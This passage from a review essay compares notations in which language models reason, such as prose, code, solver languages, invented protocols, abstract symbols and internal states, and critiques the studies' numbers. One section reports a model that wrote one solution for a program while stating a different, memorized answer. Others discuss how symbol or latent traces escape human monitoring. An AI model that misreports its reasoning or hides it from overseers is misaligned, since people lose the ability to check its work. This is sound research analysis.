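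In all three formal notations, the model only writes the problem down and a program works out the answer, but most models still did best in prose. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in prose, 64.0% in Python, 54.5% with Z3 and 53.0% in the constraint format. Part of the reason was that only 91.5% of its Python programs and 84.0% of its constraint programs ran. Only QwQ-32B, which had training in long reasoning, stayed ahead in all the formats.

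The best notation also depended on the task. GPT-4o recognised sarcasm best in prose, sorted words and matched brackets best in Python, spotted formal fallacies best with Z3, and solved law-school admission test problems best in the constraint format. This fits Gwern's expectation that notations help on particular kinds of task.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on one format at a time, using the same number of examples for each, and tested each resulting model in all four formats. GPT-4o wrote the examples, and the researchers kept only those that ran and gave the right answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on general data alone.

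| Trained on | Tested in prose | Tested in Python | Tested with Z3 | Tested in constraint format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | +5.7 | +5.1 | −0.2 | +8.7 |
| Python | +4.2 | +13.3 | +8.4 | +11.2 |
| Z3 | +3.9 | +4.4 | +14.8 | −4.8 |
| Constraint format | +4.5 | −15.8 | −8.9 | +28.1 |

Training in each format helped most when the model answered in that same format. Training in Python transferred best, with an average gain of about 8 points in the other three formats, compared with 4.5 for prose. When the model answered in prose, all four training formats gave similar gains, between 3.9 and 5.7 points.

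The 15.8-point loss in Python after constraint training may not be a general effect. When the researchers trained on constraint examples of one type of reasoning at a time (deduction, induction or explanation), accuracy in Python on those types mostly rose and never fell by more than a point.

Jiang and colleagues think Python transfers well because pretraining data contains so much code. If so, the other notations may be weaker because they are less common in that data, rather than because they are formal. Python is also more flexible, since a program can search, count and simulate as well as state conditions.

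### The same logic in a different spelling

Beiser and colleagues' comparison of solver languages, mentioned earlier, shows how much surface form can matter even without any training. Seven models translated puzzles into four languages, using an example in the prompt, and a program then solved the translated puzzles. On two collections of puzzles, average accuracy was 65.3% for first-order logic in its usual notation, 60.4% for the version in NLTK (a Python toolkit), 53.9% for answer set programming and 45.8% for Pyke, a language of if-then rules.

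The first two notations express the same logic. The researchers' software converted the usual notation to NLTK's and sent both to the same prover, so only the syntax differed. The average gap of 5 points could be chance, but individual models had larger gaps. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 33.2% in the usual notation and 15.8% in NLTK's, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 did better in NLTK's, scoring 84.1% compared with 76.5%. No notation was best for every model. Answer set programming came first for DeepSeek-R1, at 88.8%, and last for Llama-8B, at 6.8% compared with 52.0% for first-order logic.

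Many of the errors were in syntax. Answer set programming has two kinds of "not", one for what is false and one for what the program can't show to be true. This is the same distinction as between open-world and closed-world readings. Models combined the two in ways the language doesn't allow. In Pyke, they left out line breaks. Such errors lower a model's score without showing that it misunderstood the puzzle.

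In *Making LLMs Reason?*, Beiser and Penz (2025) compared only Pyke and answer set programming and found differences of up to 53.2 points, though they also varied how much context the prompt contained. They attribute the differences to models' inability to separate the form of an expression from its meaning. Beiser and colleagues suspect the cause is simply how often each language appears in the training data, and plan to test custom languages with fine-tuning.

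### Fifteen descriptions of one circuit

The notation of the question can matter even more than the notation of the answer. To test their theory of language and schemas, Yang and colleagues generated 100 questions about logic circuits, which combine true-or-false signals through gates such as "and" and "or". Each circuit had five or six inputs and 12 to 16 gates. The question was how many outputs would change if one input flipped. A program wrote every question in 15 notations, and Qwen3-32B answered them without further training.

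| Notation of the question | Correct (%) | Tokens in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 100.0 | 253 |
| Layered execution plan | 95.0 | 469 |
| Lisp tree notation | 93.8 | 327 |
| Graph adjacency notation | 90.0 | 541 |
| Ordinary prose | 88.8 | 949 |
| Reverse Polish notation | 71.3 | 274 |
| Matrix | 27.5 | 1,988 |
| Constraint format | 21.3 | 648 |
| Petri net | 13.8 | 1,002 |
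| Signal propagation trace | 12.5 | 423 |

The table leaves out five notations, which scored between 21.3% and 92.5%. Boolean expressions, with lines such as G1 = AND(A, B), scored 11 points higher than prose and used about a quarter as many tokens. But prose came sixth out of 15, ahead of most of the notations designed for structure or brevity. A Petri net, which describes a system as places and transitions between them, scored very poorly.

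Yang and colleagues attribute this to the order in which each notation presents the circuit. The Boolean expressions define each gate after the gates that feed it, so the model can work down the page, while with a Petri net it has to jump between distant lines. This explanation is plausible, and it agrees with Liu and colleagues' point about conclusions that come before their premises. But the adjacency notation, which Yang and colleagues say lacks this order, still did slightly better than prose, and the signal propagation trace, whose name suggests that it follows the signals through the circuit, came last.

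They also offer as evidence measures of how focused the model's attention is and how similar its layers are to one another. Prose scored 0.348 and 0.364, and the signal propagation trace scored 0.331 and 0.369. The two notations scored almost the same on both measures but differed by 76 points in accuracy, so the measures can't explain much of that difference.

The experiment shows that writing the question in a good notation can help a model a great deal on one kind of problem. The researchers changed only how they wrote the question, so we can't tell from the experiment what the model should write between the question and its answer.

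### Graphs in place of sentences

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, changed the trace itself. Their models write a *computational graph*, a list of quantities and operations in which each operation names its inputs. In simplified form, the sum of organs in one manatee from the earlier arithmetic problem would be:

```
n1   constant   21
n2   constant   18
n3   add        n1, n2
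```

A program then runs the graph and takes the value of the last line as the answer. For logic puzzles, the graph records which facts support which conclusion.

The models had between 2 and 4 billion parameters. They were first trained to imitate worked graphs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, with extra rewards for graphs that were well formed or shared steps with a reference solution. The table gives the average percentage correct over four models on three sets of arithmetic or mathematics problems and two sets of logical proofs.

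| Problems | Prose, imitation | Graphs, imitation | Prose, reinforcement learning | Graphs, imitation then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ (school arithmetic with altered operations) | 24 | 33 | 8 | 35 |
| iGSM (nested quantities) | 49 | 47 | 32 | 59 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 40 | 14 | 61 | 19 |
| Entailment (science proofs) | 4 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 48 | 48 | 10 | 61 |

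The fully trained graph models did best on four of the five sets, often with much shorter traces, but they had both kinds of training, while each prose model had only one. In the two imitation columns, which give the fairest comparison, graphs did better on two sets, prose did clearly better on one and slightly better on another, and the two tied on ProofWriter.

The scoring of the last two sets also favours graphs. A response counted as correct only if its whole proof matched the reference, and the graph models were rewarded for matching it. The prose models were rewarded only for the answer and the format, so their score of 0 on the science proofs doesn't mean that they couldn't reason about science.

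On the arithmetic sets, a program did the calculations for the graph models. This matters especially for GSM8k+, where the researchers changed what the arithmetic signs mean in each problem to stop models from reciting memorized answers. For example, "+" might mean "add, then subtract 2". But the correct graph stays the same, and the program applies the new meanings, so a model that had memorized the original solution could write the correct graph without accounting for the change.

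Something like this happened when Qwen3-4B also had to state an answer in its own words. Its graphs gave the right result 44.3% of the time, but its stated answers were right under the new meanings only 0.2% of the time. The stated answers matched the original ones 42.0% of the time, so the model had often written one solution for the program and reported another from memory.

On MATH, by contrast, prose with reinforcement learning beat graphs by 42 points. Senatorov and colleagues think memorization is part of the reason, because the models had probably seen many of these problems with prose solutions. Another, simpler explanation is that a graph can record a calculation only once the model knows which operations to perform, and finding them is most of the work in competition problems. A model writing prose can look for them in the text before it commits to a formula, whereas a model writing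 graphs has to find them inside its layers or by writing operations that may turn out not to help.

The researchers also tested faithfulness by editing a graph and checking whether the model's stated answer changed to match. The strictest test required the answer to match the graph both before and after the edit. After reinforcement learning, models passed it 48.2% of the time on iGSM, 40.2% on MATH and 52.4% on ProofWriter, but never on GSM8k+. The training partly rewarded models for keeping the graph and the stated answer consistent. The test included no models that reasoned in prose, so it can't show that graphs are more faithful than prose.

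### Separating notation from practice

In most of these comparisons, as described earlier, the models have had more practice with prose than with symbols, and a few thousand examples can't make up the difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest this imbalance as a reason prose succeeds, and Jiang and colleagues suggest it as a reason formal notations do poorly on hard tasks.

Some of the results support the view that models do worse in formal languages because they are less familiar with them. Python is as formal as the constraint format but far more common, and models handle it much better. Training also narrows the gap between the constraint format and prose. After Jiang and colleagues added formal examples to Qwen's training, its accuracy rose from 20.0% to 37.0% in the constraint format, but only from 49.7% to 52.7% in prose. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because models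 do better on circuit problems in Boolean expressions than in prose, even though they are trained on more English.

The cleanest test of whether one medium is better in itself would be to train models from random starting values, so that no medium benefits from earlier training. A program would generate problems and write each solution in prose, in logic and in a designed language, with the same steps in the same order. It would also write the questions in each medium. Researchers would train models on every combination of question medium and solution medium, so that symbolic solutions would not be the only ones that required translating the question. *SATQuest* already does part of this. It generates problems about whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, varies the problem and the question format independently, and checks the answers with a solver.

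For a fair comparison, all the models should also get the same kinds of training, unlike those in the graph study, and either all or none should have a program to do their arithmetic. Prose takes more tokens, which give a model more computation, so the researchers should compare the media once with equal numbers of steps and once with equal numbers of tokens. The same program should check the steps in every medium, which is possible if the prose comes from fixed sentence patterns. A learned monologue would need a separate condition, with reinforcement learning and no fixed patterns, because its hesitations and changes of course are part of what its defenders value.

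Even a perfect version of this experiment would use small models that know nothing about the world, and Goedecke's objection to the maze studies would apply to it too. Another experiment could start from an ordinary pretrained model and train it on ten, a hundred and a thousand times as many examples in each medium. If logic caught up with prose as the examples increased, it had lagged mostly for lack of practice. If the gap levelled off, the cause would be something about the notation or about the way the model had already learned to think in prose. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the gap between prose and the constraint format fell from 29.7 points to 15.7, but two measurements are too few to show whether it would close or level off.

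## Notations invented for or by models

Several research groups have recently built notations meant only for language models to reason in. These are the nearest modern counterparts of Leibniz's language, but he wanted to make mistakes visible on the page, while most of the new designers mainly want to use fewer tokens, because every token a model writes takes time and money. A short trace can be just as wrong as a long one, and it may be harder to check.

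| Medium | Who designs it | How a model learns it | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mentalese" | Researchers | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Invented protocols | Models | From a description in the prompt, without training | Mostly |
| Abstract symbols | Researchers supply blank symbols, and training gives them a use | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | No |
| Internal states | Nobody | Training that gradually replaces written steps | No |

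### Mentalese

In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, with its own symbols and grammar. *ORION* (Tanmay, Aggarwal et al., 2025) uses the name for a notation in which each reasoning step consists of an operation and an expression. Fodor's hypothesis inspired this notation but isn't evidence that it works, because the hypothesis is about human minds and doesn't specify a notation.

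One test question asks for the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. Here is most of one model's trace, with an English version beside it:

| Mentalese | English |
|---|---|
| `SET: n` | Call the first integer n. |
| `SUM: n+(n+1)+(n+2) = 3n+3` | The three integers add up to 3n + 3. |
| `EQ: 3n+3 = k^3` | This has to be a cube, k³. |
| `SET: k = 3m` | k must be a multiple of 3, so call it 3m. |
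| `SOLVE: n = 9m^3-1` | Then n is 9m³ − 1. |
| `CHECK: smallest m = 1` | The smallest possible m is 1. |
| `CALC: n = 8` | So the integers are 8, 9 and 10. |
| `ANS: 27` | Their sum is 27. |

The full trace took 122 tokens, while the original model used 1,512. Most of the lines are easy to check, but the fourth is misleading. `SET` suggests that the writer is free to choose k = 3m, but k has to be a multiple of 3 because k³ is one. This is the only step that needs an argument, and the Mentalese trace leaves out the one given in the long monologue (a prime that divides a cube also divides the number being cubed).

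To create training examples, GPT-4.1 wrote Mentalese solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems, with the right answers in its prompt. Models with 1.5 billion parameters learned to imitate these, and then went through reinforcement learning from checked answers. One version of the reward gives correct attempts a small bonus for being short:

reward = 1 + 0.1 · (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

L is the length of the attempt, and L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts at the same problem. Correct attempts of 200, 300 and 600 tokens would earn 1.1, 1.075 and 1. If only one attempt is correct, it earns 1, so the model is not penalized for a long attempt when no shorter one is correct.

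The table gives averages over six collections of mathematics problems for the stronger of the two starting models.

| Training | Correct (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.7 | 4,678 |
| Imitating Mentalese | 13.5 | 121 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 37.3 | 443 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the length bonus | 43.0 | 850 |
| Reinforcement learning with the length bonus, without Mentalese | 46.7 | 2,129 |

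Imitation alone lowered accuracy by 35 points. Tanmay and colleagues attribute this to the loss of words such as "wait" and "but", where a model can stop and change course. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the accuracy. The best Mentalese model kept 88% of its starting model's accuracy and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

Models trained on Mentalese may not have kept the notation after reinforcement learning. On the cube question, both such models wrote short English, and one corrected a slip with "Wait, no". That is only one question, but models also went back to long monologues when they could write 4,000 or 8,000 tokens during training, so the researchers set the limit at 1,000 or 2,000. The savings could therefore come from the limit and the bonus as much as from Mentalese. The study didn't train another model on the same solutions in terse English, which would have helped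 separate these causes.

Mentalese cut reinforcement learning time by a factor of seven to ten. Training also stayed stable, whereas a run without Mentalese collapsed after about 300 steps.

### Protocols that models invent

Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, have models design the notation themselves, without changing any model's parameters. They show a model some solved problems and ask it to invent a language that needs few tokens. The model describes the language with a list of symbols, a grammar and rules for using them. The researchers collect about 100 such languages and try them on new problems. They then show the model the shortest correct traces, along with the languages used in them, and ask for improved versions. They keep the best languages unchanged, and the collection is ready after five generations.

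The model also chooses which languages to use for each question. It reads a short card for each relevant language, listing its accuracy and typical length, then picks one language, takes a vote across several, or uses several in sequence. For a question about a 2 kg mass pulled with a force of 10 newtons, it might write a = F/m in a physics language and then calculate the acceleration in an algebra language.

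The table compares this method with ordinary step-by-step prompting and with Sketch-of-Thought, which prompts the model to write terse notes in human-designed styles. It gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in percent, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Problems | Ordinary steps | Terse notes | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90.9 (243) | 90.3 (107) | 91.2 (89) |
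| MATH-500 | 87.2 (878) | 81.3 (294) | 86.8 (257) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 49.1 (1,085) | 45.2 (228) | 47.7 (228) |
| AIME 2021–24 | 46.1 (4,234) | 38.0 (2,637) | 43.7 (2,361) |

The invented languages did better than terse notes of similar length, so brevity alone doesn't explain their advantage. On the hardest problems, they scored a few points lower than ordinary prose. These token counts exclude the descriptions of the languages, which add 500 to 2,000 tokens each to the prompt. Including this reusable text at a discounted rate raised the total for MATH-500 only from 245 to 283, compared with 890 for ordinary steps. Developing the languages took several days on eight graphics processors.

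A language that one model invented didn't always work well for another. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.8% to 81.8% when it used languages that the smaller Qwen3-4B had invented, but larger models did well with Qwen3-8B's languages.

Pei and colleagues present the following trace as a success. The question is how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if no two of Alice, Bob and Eve sit together, counting rotations as the same.

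| Trace | Value |
|---|---|
| `Cs n = 8, Cs k = 3` | 8 people, 3 to keep apart |
| `St1 total = (n - 1)!` | 5,040 |
| `St2 fix = (n - k - 1)!` | 24 |
| `St3 gap = (n - k)` | 5 |
| `Re ways = total * fix * gap` | 604,800 |
| `An "Total ways = 1440"` | 1,440 |

The values in the right-hand column are not part of the trace. The answer, 1,440, is correct, but the formula gives 604,800. A sound solution in prose would multiply the 4! = 24 ways to seat the other five people by the 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to put Alice, Bob and Eve in three of the five gaps between them. The trace has the 24 and the 5, but it also multiplies by the number of ways to seat all eight people with no restrictions.

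The same model's prose solution to this problem was wrong. It added 720 for seatings in which each of the three sits next to both of the others, which is impossible at a table for eight. A reader can follow that argument and correct it. The solution in notation reached the right answer, but its formula was meaningless. A calculator would have exposed the formula at once, since this notation is precise enough to check by machine. But the researchers scored only answers and token counts, so a trace like this counts in the notation's favor.

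They also prove a lower limit on the number of tokens:

expected tokens ≥ information needed about the answer / most information one token can reveal

A better language is meant to pack more information into each token, but the answer to a question with four equally likely options contains only two bits, and a single token naming the right option supplies both. The two-bit figure doesn't account for the work of finding the right option, which is what the written steps are for in the bookshelf problem.

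### Symbols with no prior meaning

Mentalese and the invented protocols still use familiar numbers, letters and abbreviations. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave models 64 new tokens with no meaning, labelled A to Z, AA, AB and so on. In their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens and then answers in ordinary text.

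They illustrate it with a car that drives to a town at 60 km/h, stops for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h. The whole trip takes four hours, and the question is how far away the town is.

| Prose | Abstract symbols |
|---|---|
| Let d be the distance. Then d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4, so 7d/240 = 3.5 and d = 120 km. | C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F |

Training alternates between two exercises. In one, the model processes a problem, a prose solution, a row of symbols and the answer, in that order. It has direct access to the prose while it processes the symbols but not while it produces the answer, so the prose can affect the answer only through the symbols. In the first round, these symbols are random. In the other exercise, the model writes symbols from the problem alone, and the researchers train it on those symbols followed by the right answer. After three rounds, they use reinforcement learning,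 in which another language model scores each response from 0 to 10.

Here are the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The token counts include the text of the answer.

| Training | Correct (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 1,205 |
| Imitating answers without steps | 85.8 | 394 |
| Prose steps, removed a few at a time | 88.6 | 169 |
| Abstract symbols, imitation only | 88.0 | 173 |
| Abstract symbols, then reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 144 |
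| Prose steps, imitation only | 89.8 | 1,522 |
| Prose steps, then reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 |

The fully trained symbol model came within two points of the best prose model while using less than a tenth of the tokens. It also did slightly better than prose at following general instructions and at answering questions that require combining several facts. However, all these models ran with their built-in thinking mode off, so this isn't a comparison with the best prose reasoning they can do.

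It is also unclear how much the symbols contribute. The method in the third row uses no symbols and trains a model to work without written steps, yet it did as well as the symbol method did before reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't try reinforcement learning with the third-row method, so some or all of the symbol method's later lead may come from the extra training.

The symbols seem to be more than filler. Shuffling them lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order matters. Larger vocabularies also helped, up to about 64 symbols, which suggests that it matters which symbol the model writes.

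On the 2025 AIME, the symbol model scored 24.4% and the prose model 25.6%. But the symbol model used an average of 3,438 tokens, of which at most 128 could be abstract symbols. The other 3,300 or so were ordinary text in the answer, so the symbols didn't replace written reasoning on hard problems.

After reinforcement learning, a few symbols were very common and most were rare, as with words in human languages. Ramji and colleagues think this suggests that the model reuses symbols for recurring concepts, but they haven't identified what any symbol stands for. In a blog post about the work, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo acknowledge that they can't yet monitor such traces in terms people understand. They suggest using symbols where cost matters most and prose where people need to read the reasoning. They add that giving up prose loses less than it seems to, because prose traces don't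 reliably reflect how the model reached its answer either.

That point is fair for faithfulness but doesn't apply to checkability. A reader can check the equation for the car's trip even if the model got its answer some other way, but can't check "C AE F" because, as far as anyone knows, it expresses no claim that could be false.

### Reasoning without any symbols

When a model writes a token, it reduces an internal state of several thousand numbers to one choice from its vocabulary. Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips this choice for part of the reasoning and uses the internal state directly as the next input. Each pass can build on the previous one's result, as with written steps. Training begins with prose solutions and gradually replaces more of their steps with internal states.

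Ramji and colleagues describe several successors. CODI (2025) trains a model's internal states to match those it has when it reasons in prose. System-1.5 Reasoning (2025) moves between words and internal states and takes shortcuts to avoid unnecessary writing. Other methods from 2025 feed back a blend of possible next tokens, roughly

next input = Σ p(token) · e(token), summed over the vocabulary

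where p is the token's probability and e is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. If the model gives "manager" a probability of 0.6 and "engineer" 0.4, the next input is a mixture of the two, and the model doesn't have to commit itself. HybridCoT (2026) alternates between internal states and text so that people can read at least part of the reasoning.

Ramji and colleagues report that methods based on internal states are still less accurate than prose. These methods are also the least readable, because a trace of internal states has no separate signs that can be counted, shuffled or compared with those in other traces, as a row of abstract symbols does.

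### How well models know Lojban

Languages such as Lojban already have a grammar, a dictionary and human readers, so a model could in principle reason in one of them. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models translate between English and 21 constructed languages, and also trained Qwen3.5-9B on eight of them. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many letter sequences and words it shared with a reference translation.

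| Language | From English, before training | From English, after | Into English, before training | Into English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | 9.0 | 43.5 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| Toki Pona | 13.3 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 41.1 |
| Klingon | 7.9 | 56.5 | 9.7 | 55.4 |
| Interlingua | 58.3 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 74.3 |

Interlingua did best from the start because its words closely resemble those of English and the Romance languages. The model could barely write Lojban before training, and Lojban still scored lowest of the eight languages for translation from English afterwards. About 45,000 Lojban-English sentence pairs were available, a tiny amount compared with the prose that models learn from.

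Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so a hovercraft becomes a "water-moving house" and an eel a "rope fish". After training, the model could write Toki Pona fairly well, but its translations into English scored lowest of the eight. Each word has to cover many meanings, and the reader must guess which one the writer meant. Leibniz, by contrast, wanted a separate sign for every simple concept.

The scores are also a poor measure of whether a translation preserves the logic of the original. A Lojban translation that used *go* ("if and only if") where it needed *ganai* ("if") would lose only a few points, although it would make the same mistake as writing ↔ for → in the puzzle about Alex. Jeong and colleagues tested translation rather than reasoning, so their results don't show whether having to choose between *go* and *ganai* would make a model less likely to conclude that Alex has no access.

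## Does training on formal logic carry over?

A model could practise logic during training and then reason in English instead of a new notation. This works only if the practice carries over. *Near transfer* means doing better on other logic puzzles, and *far transfer* means doing better on questions that don't look like logic puzzles, such as those in law, medicine or everyday life. Far transfer matters more, because a solver can already handle most logic puzzles.

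Researchers have trained models on logic before any training on English, during fine-tuning on worked solutions, and during reinforcement learning. In several of these studies, a program generated English sentences from formulas, so the model practises logical structure without learning a notation.

### Logic before English

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a small model on nothing but symbolic proofs before it saw any English. Their method, Logic-PPT (short for "logic pre-pretraining"), works like this:

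1. They collected 247 patterns of inference. Of these, 49 come from propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if", 77 from the traditional logic of syllogisms, and 121 from first-order logic.
2. A program built each proof backwards from its conclusion. To reach Q ∨ P (the sign ∨ means "or"), it could choose a pattern that needs G → Q, F → P and G ∨ F. It then looked for patterns that lead to those formulas, and continued for up to ten steps. Whatever it had not derived by then became the premises.
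3. The program made five versions of each proof with different letters.
4. The model saw the premises, the conclusion and the steps so far, and learned to predict the next step. It processed about 2.6 billion tokens in this way.
5. The researchers discarded the symbol embeddings, which turn each symbol into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which turns numbers back into symbols. They replaced both with random values for an English vocabulary and kept the 14 layers in between.
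6. They trained the whole model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

Step 5 prevents the model from retaining the meaning of "→", so anything that carries over must be in how the layers combine information.

The proofs are valid but often roundabout. One sample rearranges L ∧ (¬B ∨ C) for six steps, arrives back at the same formula, and only then makes progress. A model that learns from such proofs practices making valid steps but not choosing useful ones.

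For comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained one model without a symbolic stage and two with simpler symbolic data. One of the two learned bracket languages, in which every bracket that opens must close, as in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025). The other learned simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or merging two sets, as in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026). According to Cheng and colleagues, both earlier studies found that symbolic data helped models learn language, but neither used more than about 10 billion tokens of text.

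| Training before English | Average accuracy on 17 tasks (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 11.18 |
| Simple algorithms | 76.8 | 11.09 |
| Bracket languages | 80.3 | 11.07 |
| Logic | 87.4 | 11.07 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 11 is like choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Training on logic and training on brackets tied, with perplexity only 1% lower than with no symbolic training. All four models also levelled off at around 80% on a test of preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

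The case for logic therefore rests on the 17 tasks, nearly all of which are about language. The model has to turn "run" into "running", say who "she" is in "Alice told Bob that she would be late", or give the first letter of "AFGHANISTAN" in lower case. Only two tasks involve checking a claim against a short story, with six questions each. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether the model reasons better, or whether its advantage remains after fine-tuning.

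The choice of tasks also favours symbolic training. The researchers started with 130 tasks and kept only those on which at least one symbolically trained model reached 80%. This excludes any task that only the plain model learned. One of the 17 remaining tasks has a single question. If the average gives each task equal weight, that question can change a model's average by 5.9 points, which is most of the 7.1-point gap between logic and brackets.

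The logic model also trained on much longer examples, with up to 2,048 tokens compared with 128 in the other two symbolic conditions. The English texts that followed had the same 2,048-token limit. Some of the logic model's advantage may come from learning to connect distant parts of a text, which long sorting examples might also teach. Each condition had only one full training run.

Training on logic did seem to have a lasting effect inside the model. When the researchers removed 40% of the weights, which make up most of a model's parameters, the logic model lost 14% of its accuracy, the plain model 25% and the algorithm model 32%. The logic model apparently stored what it learned in a more compact form. It therefore needs less computing power to run, but this is little evidence of how it would handle the puzzle about Alex.

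### Code as training data

Most language models already train on a large amount of formal text, namely computer code. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues compared models trained with and without code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%, relative to the model trained without it.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen found more mixed results the same year in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* Larger shares of code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks whose answers have a strict structure, but could harm performance on grammar, word forms and knowledge of the world. Logic-PPT's largest gains included tasks on word forms. Petty and colleagues mixed code with the English text, whereas Cheng and colleagues completed the logic training before starting on English, so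 the timing may matter as well as the material.

A later study, *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), suggests that training on code helps because of the code's regular structure rather than the exact rules of a programming language. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned models on code in ten programming languages and on damaged versions of it. Scrambling the structure did more harm than making the content misleading. Pseudocode, which describes a program informally and can't run, often worked as well as real code. This fits the finding that small models trained from scratch on A\* traces from the wrong maze still improved, although Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned existing models.

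To say whether code or logical proofs are the better training material, we would need models with equal exposure to each.

### Imitating worked proofs

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, argued that models reason badly partly because they learn from human writing, which contains many fallacies. To address this, they built a successor to FLD, the collection of puzzles about gingerroots and wormholes. A program generates a random proof in formulas, then translates it into English, choosing among many phrasings for each formula. For example, F → G can become "if F, then G" or "F leads to G".

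The puzzles draw on about 100,000 words in random combinations, so a model can't answer from world knowledge. They use about 50 rules of inference. Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that a small set of basic rules can reproduce every valid inference in first-order logic. But models do poorly on the long proofs this requires, so the researchers added common shortcuts, such as inferring "if not G, then not F" from "if F, then G".

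The puzzles also teach models not to draw conclusions from incomplete premises. In early experiments, models that had learned to derive H from "F and G" and "if F and G, then H" would also derive H from F alone. For example, suppose that engineers with a security clearance have access, and that Alex is an engineer. A model that has seen only successful proofs may conclude that Alex has access, even though no premise says that Alex has a clearance. The program therefore adds up to 20 distracting facts, many of which almost support a conclusion.

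The researchers fine-tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters and tested them on 31 problem sets. The largest model improved by up to 30 points on logical reasoning, up to 10 on mathematics and code, up to 6 on judging whether one ordinary sentence follows from another, and up to 2 on a range of other tasks. These are the best results in each group, so typical gains were smaller. The gains shrink as the tests become less like the training puzzles.

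They also found it essential to stop the model from forgetting what it knew, because training on thousands of proofs about invented facts could displace true facts.

Transfer to very similar problems can be almost perfect. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained small classifiers to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of whether their conclusions were believable. A program generated the training examples, covering all 256 traditional forms and sometimes using nonsense words. The classifiers made no mistakes on the English test or on a version in 12 languages. When irrelevant premises were added in all 12 languages, accuracy was 89%, even after translation into English. These classifiers only sort syllogisms into valid and invalid, which Leibniz's number pairs can already do, so the result is not evidence for or against far transfer.

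### Deduction, induction and abduction

Morishita and colleagues taught only deduction, which goes from rules and facts to a conclusion. Induction goes from examples to a rule, and abduction from an observation to a likely explanation. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, taught all three separately, with problems that need no knowledge of the world:

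- For deduction, the model had to find truth values that make a set of formulas true together.
- For induction, it had to continue a sequence such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. (The next number is 106, because the pattern is to double, subtract 4, double and add 3.)
- For abduction, it worked backwards from a goal to the truth values that would bring it about.

Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, wrote solutions in prose, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B learned to imitate them. The researchers tried four ways of fine-tuning, some of which added layers or other components to the model. This gave 16 trained models for each kind of reasoning.

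Near transfer was sometimes large. The best Llama model trained on deduction improved from 14% to 70% on new deduction problems. The researchers tested far transfer with five tasks in ordinary language: detective stories, likely explanations of events, reasons a pronoun refers to one thing rather than another, the FOLIO logic problems, and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. They report gains of up to 14.6 points and conclude that training on deduction carries over best.

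The 14.6 points come from a single model on a single test, a Llama trained on *abduction* and tested on pronouns. The full results are less favourable. Below are the average scores on the five tests across all eight trained versions of each model.

| Trained on | Llama-3.1-8B (55.4% before) | Qwen3-8B (68.4% before) | Models that improved, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 54.0 | 66.0 | 6 |
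| Induction | 54.8 | 66.4 | 8 |
| Abduction | 56.0 | 64.8 | 7 |
| All three | 56.0 | 66.3 | 9 |

On average, training barely changed Llama's scores and lowered Qwen's. Training on deduction produced the highest score, 71.0% for one Qwen model, but also the lowest score for Llama, 48.9%, and the fewest models that improved. The claim that deduction carries over best depends on comparing only the most successful versions. On the detective stories, 31 of the 32 trained Llama models did worse than the untrained model, which itself got only 28.8% right.

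More accurate solutions did not produce better results for the Llama students. Llama-3.3-70B solved only 33% of the deduction problems in the test set, and the researchers didn't remove its wrong solutions from the training data, so most of its deductions there were probably faulty. Qwen3-30B solved 82%. Yet the Llama students trained on Llama's deduction solutions averaged 55.7% on the five realistic tests, compared with 52.3% for those trained on Qwen's. Cao and colleagues suggest that students learn better from a model whose style is like their own. If so, the students learned partly a way of writing, and the logic was less important.

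### Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles

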